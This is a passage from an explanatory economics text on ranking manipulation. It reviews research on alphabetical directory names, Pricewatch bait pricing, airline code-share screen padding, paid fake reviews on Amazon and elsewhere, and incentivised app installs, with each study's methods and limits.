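New firms had a further reason to use the trick because of the cold-start problem. In Chicago, 35% of new businesses in home services, such as plumbing and pest control, chose an "A" name, so the name can signal inexperience as well as bad work.

### The same plumbers on Google

Google sells places at the top of its results page by auction rather than sorting plumbers alphabetically. In several economic models, good firms win these auctions because a firm that satisfies more of the people who click can afford to bid more. McDevitt ran 5,477 plumbing searches in June 2009 and matched the advertisements to 85 Illinois firms. On average, those firms had more than 13 times as many complaints as firms that did not advertise on Google.

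The advertisers were also larger and more likely to serve Chicago. Adjusting for such differences lowers the ratio to about three, but the result is still the opposite of what the models predicted. McDevitt thinks that Google, like the phone book, attracts customers who don't want to search for long. He also says these customers may mainly want someone who comes immediately, in which case the advertisers could be serving them well in a way that complaint counts don't measure.

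The pattern does not hold for all advertising. Weijia Dai and co-authors worked with Yelp to give 7,209 randomly chosen restaurants three months of free advertising, and higher-rated restaurants gained more. Diners on Yelp can see a restaurant's rating and may come back if they like the food, whereas someone who hires a plumber to fix a burst pipe may not need another for years. This difference fits the theoretical prediction that good sellers have more to gain from promotion when customers return.

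### Whether the trick attracts bad firms or creates them

In McDevitt's model, each plumber's quality is fixed and determines which name the plumber chooses. But the complaint data could look much the same if the name came first and led to worse work. A plumber at the top of the list gets a steady supply of strangers who will probably never call again, so careful work pays less than it does for a plumber who relies on recommendations. In that case, listing plumbers in random order would improve their work, whereas if quality is fixed, it would only change which customers each plumber gets.

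A companion study favours the view that bad firms choose "A" names. McDevitt (2011), in *Names and Reputations*, found that a plumbing firm with a complaint record one standard deviation above the average was 133% more likely to change its name. For these firms, the complaints came before the new name. But a firm that wants to escape its reputation can pick any new name, and an "A" name might still make its work worse afterwards. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to follow the same firms before and after they moved up the list, preferably when the directory changed its order for an unrelated reason.

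### A poor memory module at the top of Pricewatch

Pricewatch provides better evidence that a ranking can create bad products, because the same shops sold good and bad versions of the same part. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) studied dozens of small retailers that advertised little and got most of their customers from the site. Unlike alphabetical order, price matters to buyers. A retailer could reach the top of the list by offering a bargain, or by moving costs and defects where the list did not show them.

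Shipping charges were the easiest way for retailers to game price order on Pricewatch. The site at first sorted by item price alone, and it became fairly common for retailers to list a memory module at $1 and add a $40 shipping charge at checkout. Pricewatch then required every retailer to offer ground shipping for no more than $11. One company responded by warning that orders shipped this way had low priority and might take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch later sorted by price including shipping, which seemed to work, at least for people content with ground delivery.

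Quality was harder to police. Retailers advertised a poor module at a very low price, often with no warranty and a 20% fee for returns, then tried to sell customers a better one. One shop's order page preselected several upgrades, so customers who wanted only the advertised module had to find and untick them. Ellison's *Add-ons as an Obfuscation Strategy on the Internet* lists customer mistakes, such as leaving an unwanted upgrade selected, among the reasons that selling add-ons leads to higher prices.

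To measure the effect of the list, Ellison and Ellison recorded Pricewatch's lowest prices every hour for a year from May 2000. They also obtained daily sales and wholesale costs from a retailer that ran two of the listed websites. Both sites sold a low-, medium- and high-quality module in each of four categories, defined by speed and capacity.

Buyers of the cheap module were very sensitive to price. In the category with the best data, Ellison and Ellison estimate a price elasticity of −24.9, meaning a 1% price increase would cut sales by roughly a quarter. Estimates across the four categories range from −17.4 to −33.1. Most of the effect came from losing position on the list. When a site fell from first to seventh, its sales of the cheap module fell by 83%.

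The same fall also cut sales of the medium-quality module by 66% and of the high-quality module by 51%, although neither was ranked on the list. The low-quality module was therefore valuable for attracting buyers to the better ones. In the two categories of smaller modules, the retailer lost a little money on the low-quality module but made about 16% on medium-quality modules and 27% on high-quality ones.

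The evidence for the bait effect is good but not conclusive. When Ellison and Ellison used prices and ranks in a neighbouring category to correct for possible hidden influences on demand, the effect on the cheap module remained, but the effects on the two better modules shrank to almost nothing, with wide margins of error. A separate test supports the original result. The retailer's two sites sold identical goods, so a fully informed buyer of a medium module had no reason to care which site ranked higher for the cheap one. But buyers of medium modules tended to choose the site with the higher rank, which suggests that they had looked at only a few shops near the top.

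A shop that advertised a decent module would have struggled to be seen. According to Ellison and Ellison, many of the cheapest modules were much more likely to have problems than ones that sometimes cost retailers only a dollar or two more. But the first and twelfth prices on the list were less than $7 apart on average, so adding $2 to the price would have moved a shop down about three places. By their estimates, falling from first to fourth cut sales of the advertised module by more than two-thirds. The retailer that supplied the data sometimes sent customers the better module without telling them, because the saving on the cheaper one was not worth the trouble of handling returns.

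The poor module made up about three-quarters of the units that the retailer sold in the best-measured category. But buyers there were choosing between a poor module at an average of $67 and a medium one at $91, and presumably few would have picked the poor one if a sound one had cost $2 more. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, retailers neglected quality because Pricewatch could measure and reward only price.

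Upgrades also weakened the price competition that the list was meant to create. When one of the retailer's sites ranked first on a list of larger modules, 63% of the units it sold were the cheap kind, compared with 35% when it ranked tenth. Cutting the price therefore attracted mainly customers who would not upgrade, so shops had less reason to cut it further. The retailer's average markup was about 12%, whereas a simple calculation from the price elasticities gives only 3% to 6%. A 12% markup is still not large, and the study does not measure whether Pricewatch left buyers worse off. eBay's later redesign of its product search is a more direct test of how ranking by price affects sellers.

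### Airlines that filled the screen

Airlines could also gain from the limited number of lines on a travel agent's screen. Partner airlines often put their own codes on each other's flights, a practice called code-sharing. A reservation system that listed every combination of codes would show the same connection between a Northwest flight and a KLM flight four times, as Northwest–Northwest, KLM–KLM, Northwest–KLM and KLM–Northwest. The US Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations; Statements of General Policy* (2002) calls such excessive listing "screen padding".

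The repeated listings could push rival flights onto later screens, and travel agents, who worked under time pressure, tended to book the first flight they saw. The department thought this might win bookings for the partners even when their partnership had not improved the service. Repeating listings was less clearly a deliberate trick than choosing a name that starts with "A", because airlines had other reasons to share codes and the reservation systems controlled how many combinations appeared.

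European rules already limited a shared flight to two listings. American Airlines wanted a single listing that carried all the codes, which Continental said was not technically feasible. Continental also objected to the European limit, because a flight with three partners would appear under only two of them. The US Department of Transportation tentatively favoured some limit, but in *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) it decided to let most of its rules for reservation systems lapse that January and the rest in July. It noted that two systems, Sabre and Amadeus, were already limiting repeated listings themselves.

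The European Parliament and Council kept the European Union's limit in *Regulation (EC) No 80/2009* (2009), which allowed each travel option to appear only once in the main display, except that up to two code-share partners could each have a listing. The United States later turned to disclosure with *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016), a rule in the Federal Register. It required airlines and ticket agents to identify code-share flights on the first page of search results, where a traveller could see that two listings might be the same plane.

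## Field data on fake reviews in retail marketplaces

A fake review works only if readers mistake it for a real one, so researchers, like shoppers, have trouble telling which sellers buy them. Early studies inferred fakes from patterns across many businesses. Later researchers found the places where sellers recruit reviewers and observed the recruiting directly.

### Inferring fakes from who would gain

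Anyone could post a hotel review on TripAdvisor, but only customers could post one on Expedia. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, used this difference to look for fakes. A dirty hotel should get bad reviews on both sites, so an excess on TripAdvisor could come from people who never stayed there, or from TripAdvisor's users being harder to please. To distinguish between these explanations, Mayzlin and colleagues checked whether the excess was larger where a neighbouring hotel had more to gain from faking. They argued that independent hotels whose owners have no other hotels gain the most, and branded chain hotels whose owners have several gain the least.

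Suppose a hotel next to an independent hotel has 20% bad reviews on TripAdvisor and 14% on Expedia, a gap of 6 points, while similar hotels next to a chain hotel have a gap of 4 points. The extra 2 points would be the estimated effect of the neighbour's stronger incentive to fake reviews. In the actual data, Mayzlin and colleagues found that hotels whose neighbours had a strong incentive to fake had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia. The hotels with the strong incentive also had a greater share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, so owners seem to have both praised their own hotels and attacked their neighbours. The method cannot identify individual fake reviews, and it would miss faking that chains and independents do equally.

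Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurants on Yelp, which filters out reviews its software flags as suspicious. They used the filtered reviews, roughly 16% of the total, as a proxy for fraud. Because a filter can catch honest reviews and miss fake ones, the data don't support the claim, in Boston University's account of the research, that at least 16% of the reviews are fake. According to the same account, the worst offenders were restaurants trying to offset bad reviews, and chains were the least likely to cheat. Some restaurants also posted bad reviews of competitors who served the same customers.

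These results resemble McDevitt's finding that worse plumbers were more likely to game alphabetical order. But the results depend on how Yelp's filter works. If the software is more likely to filter a five-star review when a restaurant averages two stars, poor restaurants will have more filtered reviews even if they cheat no more than good ones. Luca and Zervas give evidence for using filtered reviews as a proxy for fake ones, but a stronger test requires knowing which businesses paid for reviews.

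### How sellers recruit reviewers on Facebook

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) uses data from private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. The groups were easy to find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020 there were about 23 groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews, though many people probably belonged to several. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, and new ones quickly appeared.

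A seller posts a photo of the product and arranges the details by private message. The reviewer searches for the product on Amazon by keyword, because a direct link might alert Amazon, and buys it at full price. The seller usually asks the reviewer to wait ten days and then post a long five-star review, preferably with photos. Once the review is up, the seller refunds the purchase through PayPal. For about 15% of products, sellers also offered reviewers a commission, which averaged $6.24.

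The refunded order is a form of brushing. It adds to the product's sales count and earns the review Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label. Many of the reviewers never use the product or even open the box. A comparison like the one between TripAdvisor and Expedia would not expose these reviews, because the reviewers are customers.

Most of the expense is the product itself. For a product with price P and production cost m, He and colleagues calculate the cost of one fake review as

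m + P(τ + f + c),

where τ is sales tax (6.56%), f is the PayPal fee (2.9%) and c is Amazon's commission (8% in some categories). An ordinary sale earns the seller P(1 − c) − m. If a $25 product costs $15 to make, a fake review costs $19.37 and an ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 more sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs $24.37, a sale earns only $3, and the seller needs 8.1 more sales.

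Cheaply made products therefore have an advantage, and He and colleagues expect them to be lower in quality. This gives worse firms a reason to manipulate more than better ones, whereas Dellarocas's model left open which would do so. The calculation omits the risk of punishment and counts each extra customer as one sale, although buyers of a good product may return.

It also helps explain why He and colleagues saw no seller buying bad reviews of a rival. A seller who did so would have to reimburse the reviewer for the full price of the rival's product, about $27 with tax and fees, and other competitors would share the benefit. On a site where anyone can post, sabotaging a rival takes little more than the time to write a review.

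### Which products bought reviews

Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants picked about 1,500 products from the groups, regardless of product type. No category made up more than 13% of the sample, and humidifiers, the most common product, made up about 1%. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands. He and colleagues found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products, and 84% of those products came from sellers in mainland China.

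Most of the products were neither new nor badly rated. Their median age was about five months when the recruiting began, compared with 15 months for competing products, and only 94 were in their first month on Amazon. They averaged 4.4 stars, slightly above their competitors' 4.2, and had a median of 45 reviews. These ratings may already have included fake reviews from earlier campaigns, so the 4.4 average is poor evidence of quality, and the apparent conflict with the Yelp finding that restaurants with weak reputations cheat most may not be real.

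Weak sales appear to have motivated sellers more often than weak ratings did, since sales had typically been falling for several weeks before a campaign started. Once it started, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and the average new rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, and the products moved up substantially in Amazon's search results. The rise in ratings began to fade after two weeks, but the better search position lasted for at least two months after the recruiting stopped.

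These figures don't show how much the reviews increased demand. Some of the additional sales were the reviewers' own orders, and some products would probably have recovered anyway. Many sellers also cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time.

### Amazon's mass deletion in March 2020

Amazon normally removes suspicious reviews too late to prevent these gains. It eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers He and colleagues saw recruiting reviewers, compared with 23% for other products. The deleted reviews had higher ratings, more photos and longer text than the rest. Sellers ask for those features, which suggests that Amazon was correctly identifying fake reviews. But the median deleted review stayed up for 53 days, while the median campaign lasted six days.

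In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, so some sellers who began recruiting fake reviewers around then got little or no increase in reviews. Sherry He and colleagues used 74 of these sellers' products as a control group. The first Facebook posts recruiting reviewers for them appeared between two weeks before and one week after 15 March. The treated group was the 1,307 products whose sellers began recruiting at other times, and the researchers used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect on sales. Sellers in both groups wanted fake reviews, so the comparison removes much of the bias that arises because sellers turn to fake reviews when sales are falling. Recruited reviewers presumably ordered the control products too, so the comparison should also remove most of the effect of these sham orders.

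He and colleagues tested four assumptions behind this estimate:

- **Amazon did not pick the control products for a reason connected with their sales.** The deletions were concentrated on particular reviewers rather than particular products. But the control products were older, with lower recent ratings and about twice as many reviews, so He and colleagues matched them to similar treated products.
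- **The deletion worked.** The control products had no significant increase in their total number of reviews, while the total for treated products grew by about 10% more.
- **The two groups did not differ in their other marketing.** Changes in price, coupons and sponsored listings were similar.
- **Sales in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the fake reviews.** The weekly differences before recruiting were not statistically significant, although they were already drifting in the treated products' favour.

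The outcome is Amazon's sales rank, where 1 is the best seller. If two products both started at rank 10,000, then by the study's estimates the control product would slip to about 12,200 and the treated product would climb to about 8,400. The treated product's rank number would be 31% lower than the control's. He and colleagues report the gap as 45.5%, which is how much higher the control's number is than the treated product's. Their 16% figure is the treated product's climb from its own starting rank, which leaves out the decline it avoided. All three percentages compare rank numbers, not units sold.

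The date of the deletion is a concern because the pandemic upended American shopping in the same month. The regression removes any shock that hit all products equally in a given week, but not one that hit the control products harder. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with false deletion dates four weeks earlier and four weeks later. Products that started recruiting around the false dates did about as well as the others. Since the later date was also during the pandemic, this makes it less likely that the pandemic explains the result. With only 74 control products, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the evidence that fake reviews raise sales is fairly strong.

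### Whether good new products buy reviews to get started

Fake reviews might work much like advertising if the sellers who bought them mainly had good new products facing the cold-start problem. Honest customers would then keep the ratings high after the sellers stopped paying, and sales would hold up.

*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a shorter account of He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's study, reports that the average rating in new reviews fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 in the eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers. Sales also fell, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%.

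Some of the rise in the share of one-star reviews occurs simply because the fake reviews stop. If 15 of every 100 honest reviews give one star, adding 60 fake five-star reviews lowers the share to 9%. The share returns to 15% when the fakes stop, even if the product and its customers haven't changed. Comparing ratings after the campaign with those from the weeks before it avoids this problem. New ratings averaged about 4.3 stars before the campaign and were lower after it. The inflated ratings may have drawn in customers who expected something better. Other customers may have given one star to pull the average back down, which would still suggest that they felt misled.

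The text of the complaints somewhat supports this explanation. He and colleagues trained a classifier to tell one-star reviews written before a campaign from those written after it. The later reviews more often contained words such as "broke", "stop work" and "waste money", while the earlier ones more often mentioned something specific to the product, such as a duvet or a milk frother. But the version of the classifier that produced these words was right only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so the two sets of reviews overlapped heavily.

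He et al. separately examined products listed on Amazon for under four months with no more than eight reviews, which made up about 10% of the sample. Their sales rank number fell by about 40% in the first two weeks of recruiting reviewers, compared with 21% for the other products, so fake reviews helped them get noticed. But more than two weeks after recruiting ended, their new ratings were down by about 0.33 stars, compared with 0.15 for the rest. Two months after sellers stopped buying reviews, more than 20% of new ratings for products listed for less than 60 days were one star.

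New products often start with a perfect five stars from a handful of reviews, so their ratings tend to fall even without fake reviews. The averages may also hide some good products that fake reviews helped. Even so, the data give little support to the idea that fake reviews are typically bought for good new products. He and colleagues (2022), the published version of the study, conclude that sellers use fake reviews mostly for low-quality products.

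Paying for reviews may attract better sellers if the payment doesn't depend on the rating. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) cites research on Taobao, the Chinese marketplace, in which high-quality sellers chose to join a system of incentivised reviews and the market worked better as a result. Sellers who offer incentivised reviews usually pay whether or not the review is favourable, so a seller with a poor product has less reason to want one. Sellers who recruit reviewers on Facebook, by contrast, give the refund only for a five-star review.

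### Finding buyers through the reviewers they share

Sellers who recruit fake reviewers in the same Facebook groups end up with many of the same reviewers. A humidifier and a dog brush whose sellers don't buy reviews might each have 200 reviewers and none in common, because Amazon has millions of customers. If both sellers recruit on Facebook, several people may have reviewed both products. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) used this pattern to identify products that buy reviews.

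The researchers linked any two products that had a reviewer in common and measured each product's place in the network. The most useful measure was the clustering coefficient, which is high when the products linked to a product are also linked to one another. For example, a humidifier that shares reviewers with a dog brush and a phone case has a higher coefficient if the brush and the case also share reviewers. Another measure, eigenvector centrality, is high for products linked to other well-connected products.

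He and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the products, including the roughly 1,500 from Facebook and 2,714 competitors, and tested it on the rest. The table shows the results for different kinds of information.

| Information used | Correct overall | Buyers identified | Other products cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 82% | 80% | 84% |
| Ratings, review dates and similar data | 81% | 75% | 86% |
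| Review text | 77% | 56% | 93% |
| Images | 60% | 34% | 79% |
| All of the above | 86% | 83% | 88% |

Shared reviewers were only slightly more informative than ratings and dates. Their main advantage is that they would be harder for sellers to disguise. A seller can ask for different wording or spread the reviews over several weeks, but finding new people willing to write fakes is more difficult. In an interview for Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, Hollenbeck says that text-based methods often fail because paid reviewers have a strong incentive to sound authentic.

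AI-written reviews should make text even less useful for detecting fakes, but they shouldn't change the economics of the Facebook scheme much. In the earlier example, the $19.37 cost of a fake review covered the product, taxes and fees, not the writing. A seller would still need a real customer account to place the order, and that account would still appear in the network.

An accuracy of 82% is too low to justify automatic bans. If sellers bought fake reviews for 50 of 1,000 products, the classifier, using only shared reviewers, would catch about 40 of those products and wrongly flag about 153 others. Sherry He and colleagues suggest lowering suspected products in search results instead, which would take away the reward for cheating. They also warn that banning sellers could lead some to buy fake reviews for a rival to get the rival banned.

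The test may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because all the known buyers came from the same few Facebook groups and may share more reviewers than sellers who recruit in different places. It may also understate it, because some of the competitors may have bought reviews without the researchers seeing it, and correctly flagging them would count as an error. Hollenbeck told Nautilus that when he sees ten nearly identical white-noise machines on Amazon, he can "almost guarantee" that all the sellers are buying fake reviews.

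He and colleagues also applied the approach to about 65,000 home and kitchen products without knowing which ones had sellers who bought reviews. They sorted the products into 20 groups by network position, ratings and similar data. Two groups containing 3.4% of the products held about 70% of those suspected of having bought reviews. But the classifier they had already trained was used to identify the suspected products, and it relied heavily on the same network measures, so this is not an independent test.

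In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) use only public data to detect recruited reviewers. Their method identified 92.2% of the recruited reviewers that researchers had observed independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews it found, 87 were for products that had appeared in Facebook recruitment groups. In Amazon reviews up to 2023, it found that about one in eight five-star reviews labelled "Verified Purchase" fit a pattern of coordinated recruitment. Some of those may be honest reviews that happen to fit the pattern, and the method would miss recruitment that leaves no such pattern.

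### Effects on honest sellers, prices and Amazon

Fake reviews can affect even shoppers who never buy a product that has them. Gandhi and colleagues separate two effects, which they call misinformation and mistrust. Misinformation leads some shoppers to choose a worse product because its rating is inflated. Mistrust leads shoppers to discount every high rating, including honest ones, because they know some are fake.

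Both effects also change prices. An honest seller that loses customers to a rival with fake reviews may cut its price, which benefits the people who still buy from it. When shoppers mistrust ratings, sellers of good products find it harder to stand out and have to compete more on price. But the seller with fake reviews can charge more. A shopper who would have bought its product anyway is harmed only by any price increase, so most of the harm falls on people who would otherwise have bought something else or nothing.

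Gandhi and colleagues combined data on the products from the Facebook groups and on competing products with a survey of Amazon shoppers' beliefs to estimate the overall effect of fake reviews. The shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but were poor at telling which products had them. The researchers then built a demand model and used it to simulate the market with and without fake reviews.

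In the 2024 draft, fake reviews cost consumers about $0.24, or 1% of the median purchase price. They led the median seller with fake reviews to charge $0.23 more and the median honest seller to charge $0.06 less. The harm from misinformation alone would have been considerably greater, but mistrust offset part of it. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, which describes the 2025 version, reports that fake reviews raised unit sales by an average of 27.2% for sellers who bought them and lowered honest sellers' unit sales by 4.4%.

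These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how shoppers infer quality from ratings. They also leave out long-run effects on which sellers enter the market. The loss to shoppers could be much larger than 1% if honest newcomers give up because nobody believes their ratings, or smaller if fake reviews help some good newcomers get started.

The two versions of the study differ on whether Amazon gains from fake reviews. In the 2024 draft, Amazon would lose a little revenue if fake reviews and the resulting mistrust disappeared. In the later version, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. The net effect may be small enough that changes to the model can reverse it. The argument that Amazon has little incentive to remove fake reviews is more persuasive in the short run. As UCLA Anderson Review explains, quietly removing fakes reduces the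 sales they generate without giving shoppers any reason to trust the remaining reviews. In the model, Amazon would earn the most by convincing the public that it polices reviews strictly while blocking only enough fakes to be believed.

Amazon may also have accidentally made fake reviews more effective when it began placing AI-generated summaries above customers' reviews in August 2023. The software identifies the topics that reviews mention most often, then measures opinion using only the reviews that mention them. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* that this gives fake reviews too much weight. A paid reviewer who has barely used a blender will probably praise its quality and value, as many others do, while a real customer may describe how it handles frozen mango, a less common topic that the summary may leave out.

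Zhai and Ching found that fake reviews mentioned more of the common topics. After the summaries appeared, products with low grades on RateBud, which rates the credibility of reviews, improved their sales rank by 20% on average. Products that Amazon sells itself, which are less likely to have fake reviews, fell in rank by about 10%. This comparison is less direct than the one based on the Facebook groups, because neither measure shows which sellers paid for reviews. Something else may also have favoured outside sellers over Amazon's own products in the same period. The finding about common topics is less open to these doubts, and it suggests that a summary can be biased even if it accurately reports what most reviews have in common.

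## Measurements of paid installs and ratings in app stores

Most of the cost of a fake review on Amazon is the product the reviewer orders. Most apps are free, so a developer can buy a fake customer for a few cents. Developers usually buy incentivised installs, in which people receive money or game credit for installing an app they may have no interest in using.

### What charts and search reward

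Apple and Google both use downloads and ratings to rank apps, and the pace of installs matters as well as the total. AppTweak, which sells ranking tools, lists both the volume and the frequency of installs in its guide *What are the top Google Play ranking factors?* A few thousand installs in one weekend may raise an app's ranking more than the same number spread over a year.

Apps that appear on a chart attract users who would never have searched for them. According to MacRumors' *Apple Warns Developers Not to Manipulate App Store Rankings* (2012), one company allegedly offered, for $5,000, to have bots download an app until it reached Apple's top 25. Apple told developers to avoid any service that guaranteed a chart position.

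Google later gave more weight to what happens after the install. In February 2017 it announced that it would promote games "based on engagement, not just installs", as the app marketing agency Phiture (2017) reported. Bankhead (2018), a Google product director, wrote in *Improving discovery of quality apps and games on the Play Store* that the store recommended apps more often if they had few crashes, few uninstalls and high retention, meaning that users kept using them. He added that this led people to play their downloaded games more often, but gave no figures.

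### A test app with 1,679 paid installs

*Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store* (Farooqi, Feal and colleagues, 2020), the main study of paid installs, describes how the trade worked in 2019. A developer paid a network to advertise an offer, such as "Install and Reach level 10", inside other apps, many of which promised users easy money. Once a user completed the task, a tracking company confirmed it. The network and the app that showed the offer each kept a share of the payment, and the user got the rest.

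Farooqi and colleagues call a network "vetted" if it checks its customers, for example by asking for tax documents. Some vetted networks also require thousands of dollars up front. An unvetted network may accept any developer who can pay $20. One unvetted network, RankApp, openly advertised that it could raise an app's rank on Google Play.

To test the service, the researchers published a simple voice memo app and ordered 500 installs from each of three networks: the vetted Fyber and the unvetted ayeT-Studios and RankApp. They received 1,679 installs. Google's developer statistics showed that nobody found the app through search or charts during the campaigns, but its public install count rose from zero to more than 1,000. Google Play shows this count only in broad bands, so Google may have filtered out some of the paid installs, but it must have counted at least 1,000.

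The app's only function was recording, and 44% of users from Fyber and ayeT-Studios pressed the record button, compared with 6% from RankApp. Almost half of RankApp's installs sent no data to the researchers' server, probably because nobody opened the app. A day after installing it, only seven people across all three networks pressed the button.

Most of these users seem to have been doing small tasks for a living or pocket money. Among RankApp's users, 98% had at least one other app with a word such as "money" or "cash" in its name, as did 42% of Fyber's. Eighteen of the installs came from modified phones on the same wireless network, which suggests someone was running a small device farm.

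Farooqi and colleagues used a plain voice memo app, which gives people little reason to come back, and they could not afford ordinary advertising for comparison. But Google found a similar pattern in its own data. Nagayama and Woodward (2017) report in *Google Play's policy on incentivized ratings, reviews, and installs* that users paid to install an app generally left sooner and bought less than users who came through other advertising or found the app themselves.

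### What 922 apps paid for

Farooqi and colleagues also monitored the offers inside eight of these money-making apps from March to June 2019. They found 2,126 offers for 922 apps across seven networks.

| What the user had to do | Share of offers | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Install and open the app | 47% | $0.06 |
| Use the app, for example by reaching a level | 37% | $0.50 |
| Register an account | 11% | $0.34 |
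| Buy something in the app | 5% | $2.98 |

An install from ordinary advertising cost about $1.22 at the time, roughly 20 times the $0.06 for a paid install. The true gap was probably smaller, because the $0.06 is only what the user could cash out. The developer also had to cover the shares kept by the network and the app that showed the offer.

The apps on the unvetted networks were mostly new and little known. The median app on RankApp was 33 days old and had 100 installs, so the developers were probably, in many cases, trying to overcome the cold-start problem. The vetted networks attracted established apps, typically with at least 500,000 installs. Apple Music and LinkedIn appeared on vetted networks, although TikTok appeared on an unvetted one.

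Some of these companies may not have known about the offers. The researchers wrote to the developers of 136 popular apps, and the three who replied said they had been unaware of the campaigns. One had hired several marketing firms to find ordinary users. A marketing firm can charge a developer for ordinary installs, deliver cheaper ones from these offers and keep the difference, in which case the developer is a victim.

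### Installs, charts and venture funding

The researchers then compared the advertised apps with 300 ordinary Android apps. They checked whether each app's public install count rose during its campaign, whether it entered a chart, and whether its developer later raised money from investors. They tracked the ordinary apps' installs and chart positions for 25 days, the average length of a campaign.

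| Apps | Install count rose | Entered a chart | Raised funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary apps | 2% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| Advertised on vetted networks | 12% | 7.5% | 15.6% |
| Advertised on unvetted networks | 16% | 2.5% | 13.9% |

The difference in installs was statistically significant for both kinds of network, but the differences in charts and funding were significant only for the vetted networks. The funding figures cover only the minority of developers that the researchers could find in Crunchbase, a database of company investments.

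This comparison is correlational, as Farooqi and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who buys installs is probably also trying to grow in other ways, such as ordinary advertising, and a company seeking investors has a particular reason to do so. The install figures also depend on an app's starting size. A new app can reach the next band of Google's public count with a few hundred more installs, while an app that already has a million may need millions more. This may explain why the cheaper, unvetted networks seemed to raise more apps' counts.

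Individual cases are suggestive but have the same weakness. A game called World on Fire entered the chart of top-grossing apps a few days after it began paying users to "Install & Make any purchase". Dashlane, a password manager, raised $30 million about two weeks after one campaign and $110 million about two weeks after another. Investors usually take longer than two weeks over deals this large, so the campaigns may have had little to do with their decisions.

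### From selling installs to selling activity

More than half of the offers required users to do something after installing the app. An install cost $0.06 and activity cost $0.50, so a developer who wanted only a higher install count would have had no reason to pay for activity. Networks sold activity, and it became worth buying once Google rewarded engagement.

The chart results fit this explanation. On four of the five vetted networks, at least three-quarters of the offers required activity, and apps on vetted networks entered the charts more often than ordinary apps did. RankApp sold only installs with no further activity, and apps on the unvetted networks did no better than ordinary apps. Besides Google's change, developers had other reasons to buy activity, because active users see more advertising and make an app look better to investors.

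Rewarding activity does make gaming more expensive. Dou, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering Download Fraud Activities in Mobile App Markets*, put a test app in a large Android store run by a phone maker and bought fake downloads from four suppliers. One delivered 10,000 downloads in about 12 minutes. All of these downloads were crude fakes that could raise the number displayed to users but had little effect on the store's ranking. From their dealings with suppliers and from task websites, the researchers estimated the price of 10,000 fakes of each kind:

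- **$5** to raise the displayed count.
- **$70** for downloads realistic enough to improve an app's position in search.
- **$1,400** for people who would register or keep signing in.

The most expensive kind of gaming was also the hardest to detect, because paid workers behave almost exactly like regular users inside the store. Rewarding retention may therefore reduce gaming but make what remains harder to detect.

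Kleinberg and Raghavan's model helps explain why adding more metrics may not prevent manipulation. Combining metrics works best when each form of manipulation raises only one of them, but a user paid to reach level 10 of a game raises its install count, time spent in the app and perhaps retention.

### How the stores' rules changed

Apple bans incentivised installs, so many networks don't offer them for iPhones. It has been less consistent about rewards for other actions. In 2014 it rejected apps that rewarded users for watching adverts or sharing on social media, partly under a rule against manipulating rankings (MacRumors, *Apple Cracking Down on Apps That Incentivize Ad Watching, Social Sharing*, 2014). The February 2026 version of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* still forbids apps from forcing users to rate them or download other apps, and bans any manipulation of charts, search or reviews.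 But it allows apps to reward actions such as completing a level or watching an advert.

Google has been more tolerant. In 2016, it announced better filters for fraudulent installs. The following year, Nagayama and Woodward explained that Google accepted incentivised installs as a way to find users, but not to manipulate rank. If it judged that a developer was trying to do the latter, it would filter out the installs, take the app off the top charts and perhaps remove it from the store.

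Farooqi and colleagues saw little sign of enforcement in 2019. Public install counts fell for only 2% of the apps on unvetted networks and for none on vetted ones. Google may have acted more often than this suggests, because public counts are shown in broad bands that would hide many deductions, and Google could ignore paid installs in its charts without changing the public count.

Google later banned apps whose main function is paying users to install other apps. Its current policy, *User Ratings, Reviews, and Installs*, lists such apps as an example of manipulation, whereas the 2017 version listed incentivised installs in general.

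Freecash, an app owned by the Berlin company Almedia, shows how large this business has become. Almedia says the app has more than 80 million users and has paid out over $300 million, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Almedia’s Freecash returns to Apple App Store following removal*. Freecash pays users to complete timed challenges in mobile games, according to Malwarebytes' *Get paid to scroll TikTok?* (2026). Payments range from a cent for a few minutes of daily play to more than $100 for reaching a high level within the time limit. Almedia says the service matches developers with people likely to spend money on their games. If the matching works, the developer gains real customers, who may enjoy the games.

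Freecash reached number two in the US App Store in early 2026, helped by adverts that promised people money for scrolling through TikTok. Users who installed it found offers to play games instead. Apple removed the app in April, after the news site TechCrunch asked about it, and cited rules against scams and misleading marketing, according to MacRumors' *Apple Removes Freecash App From App Store After Months of Data Harvesting* (2026). Apple's stated objection was to deception, not to paying people to play. Almedia denied using deceptive marketing. The app returned to Google Play in May and to Apple's store about five weeks later.

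### Paid ratings and well-timed requests

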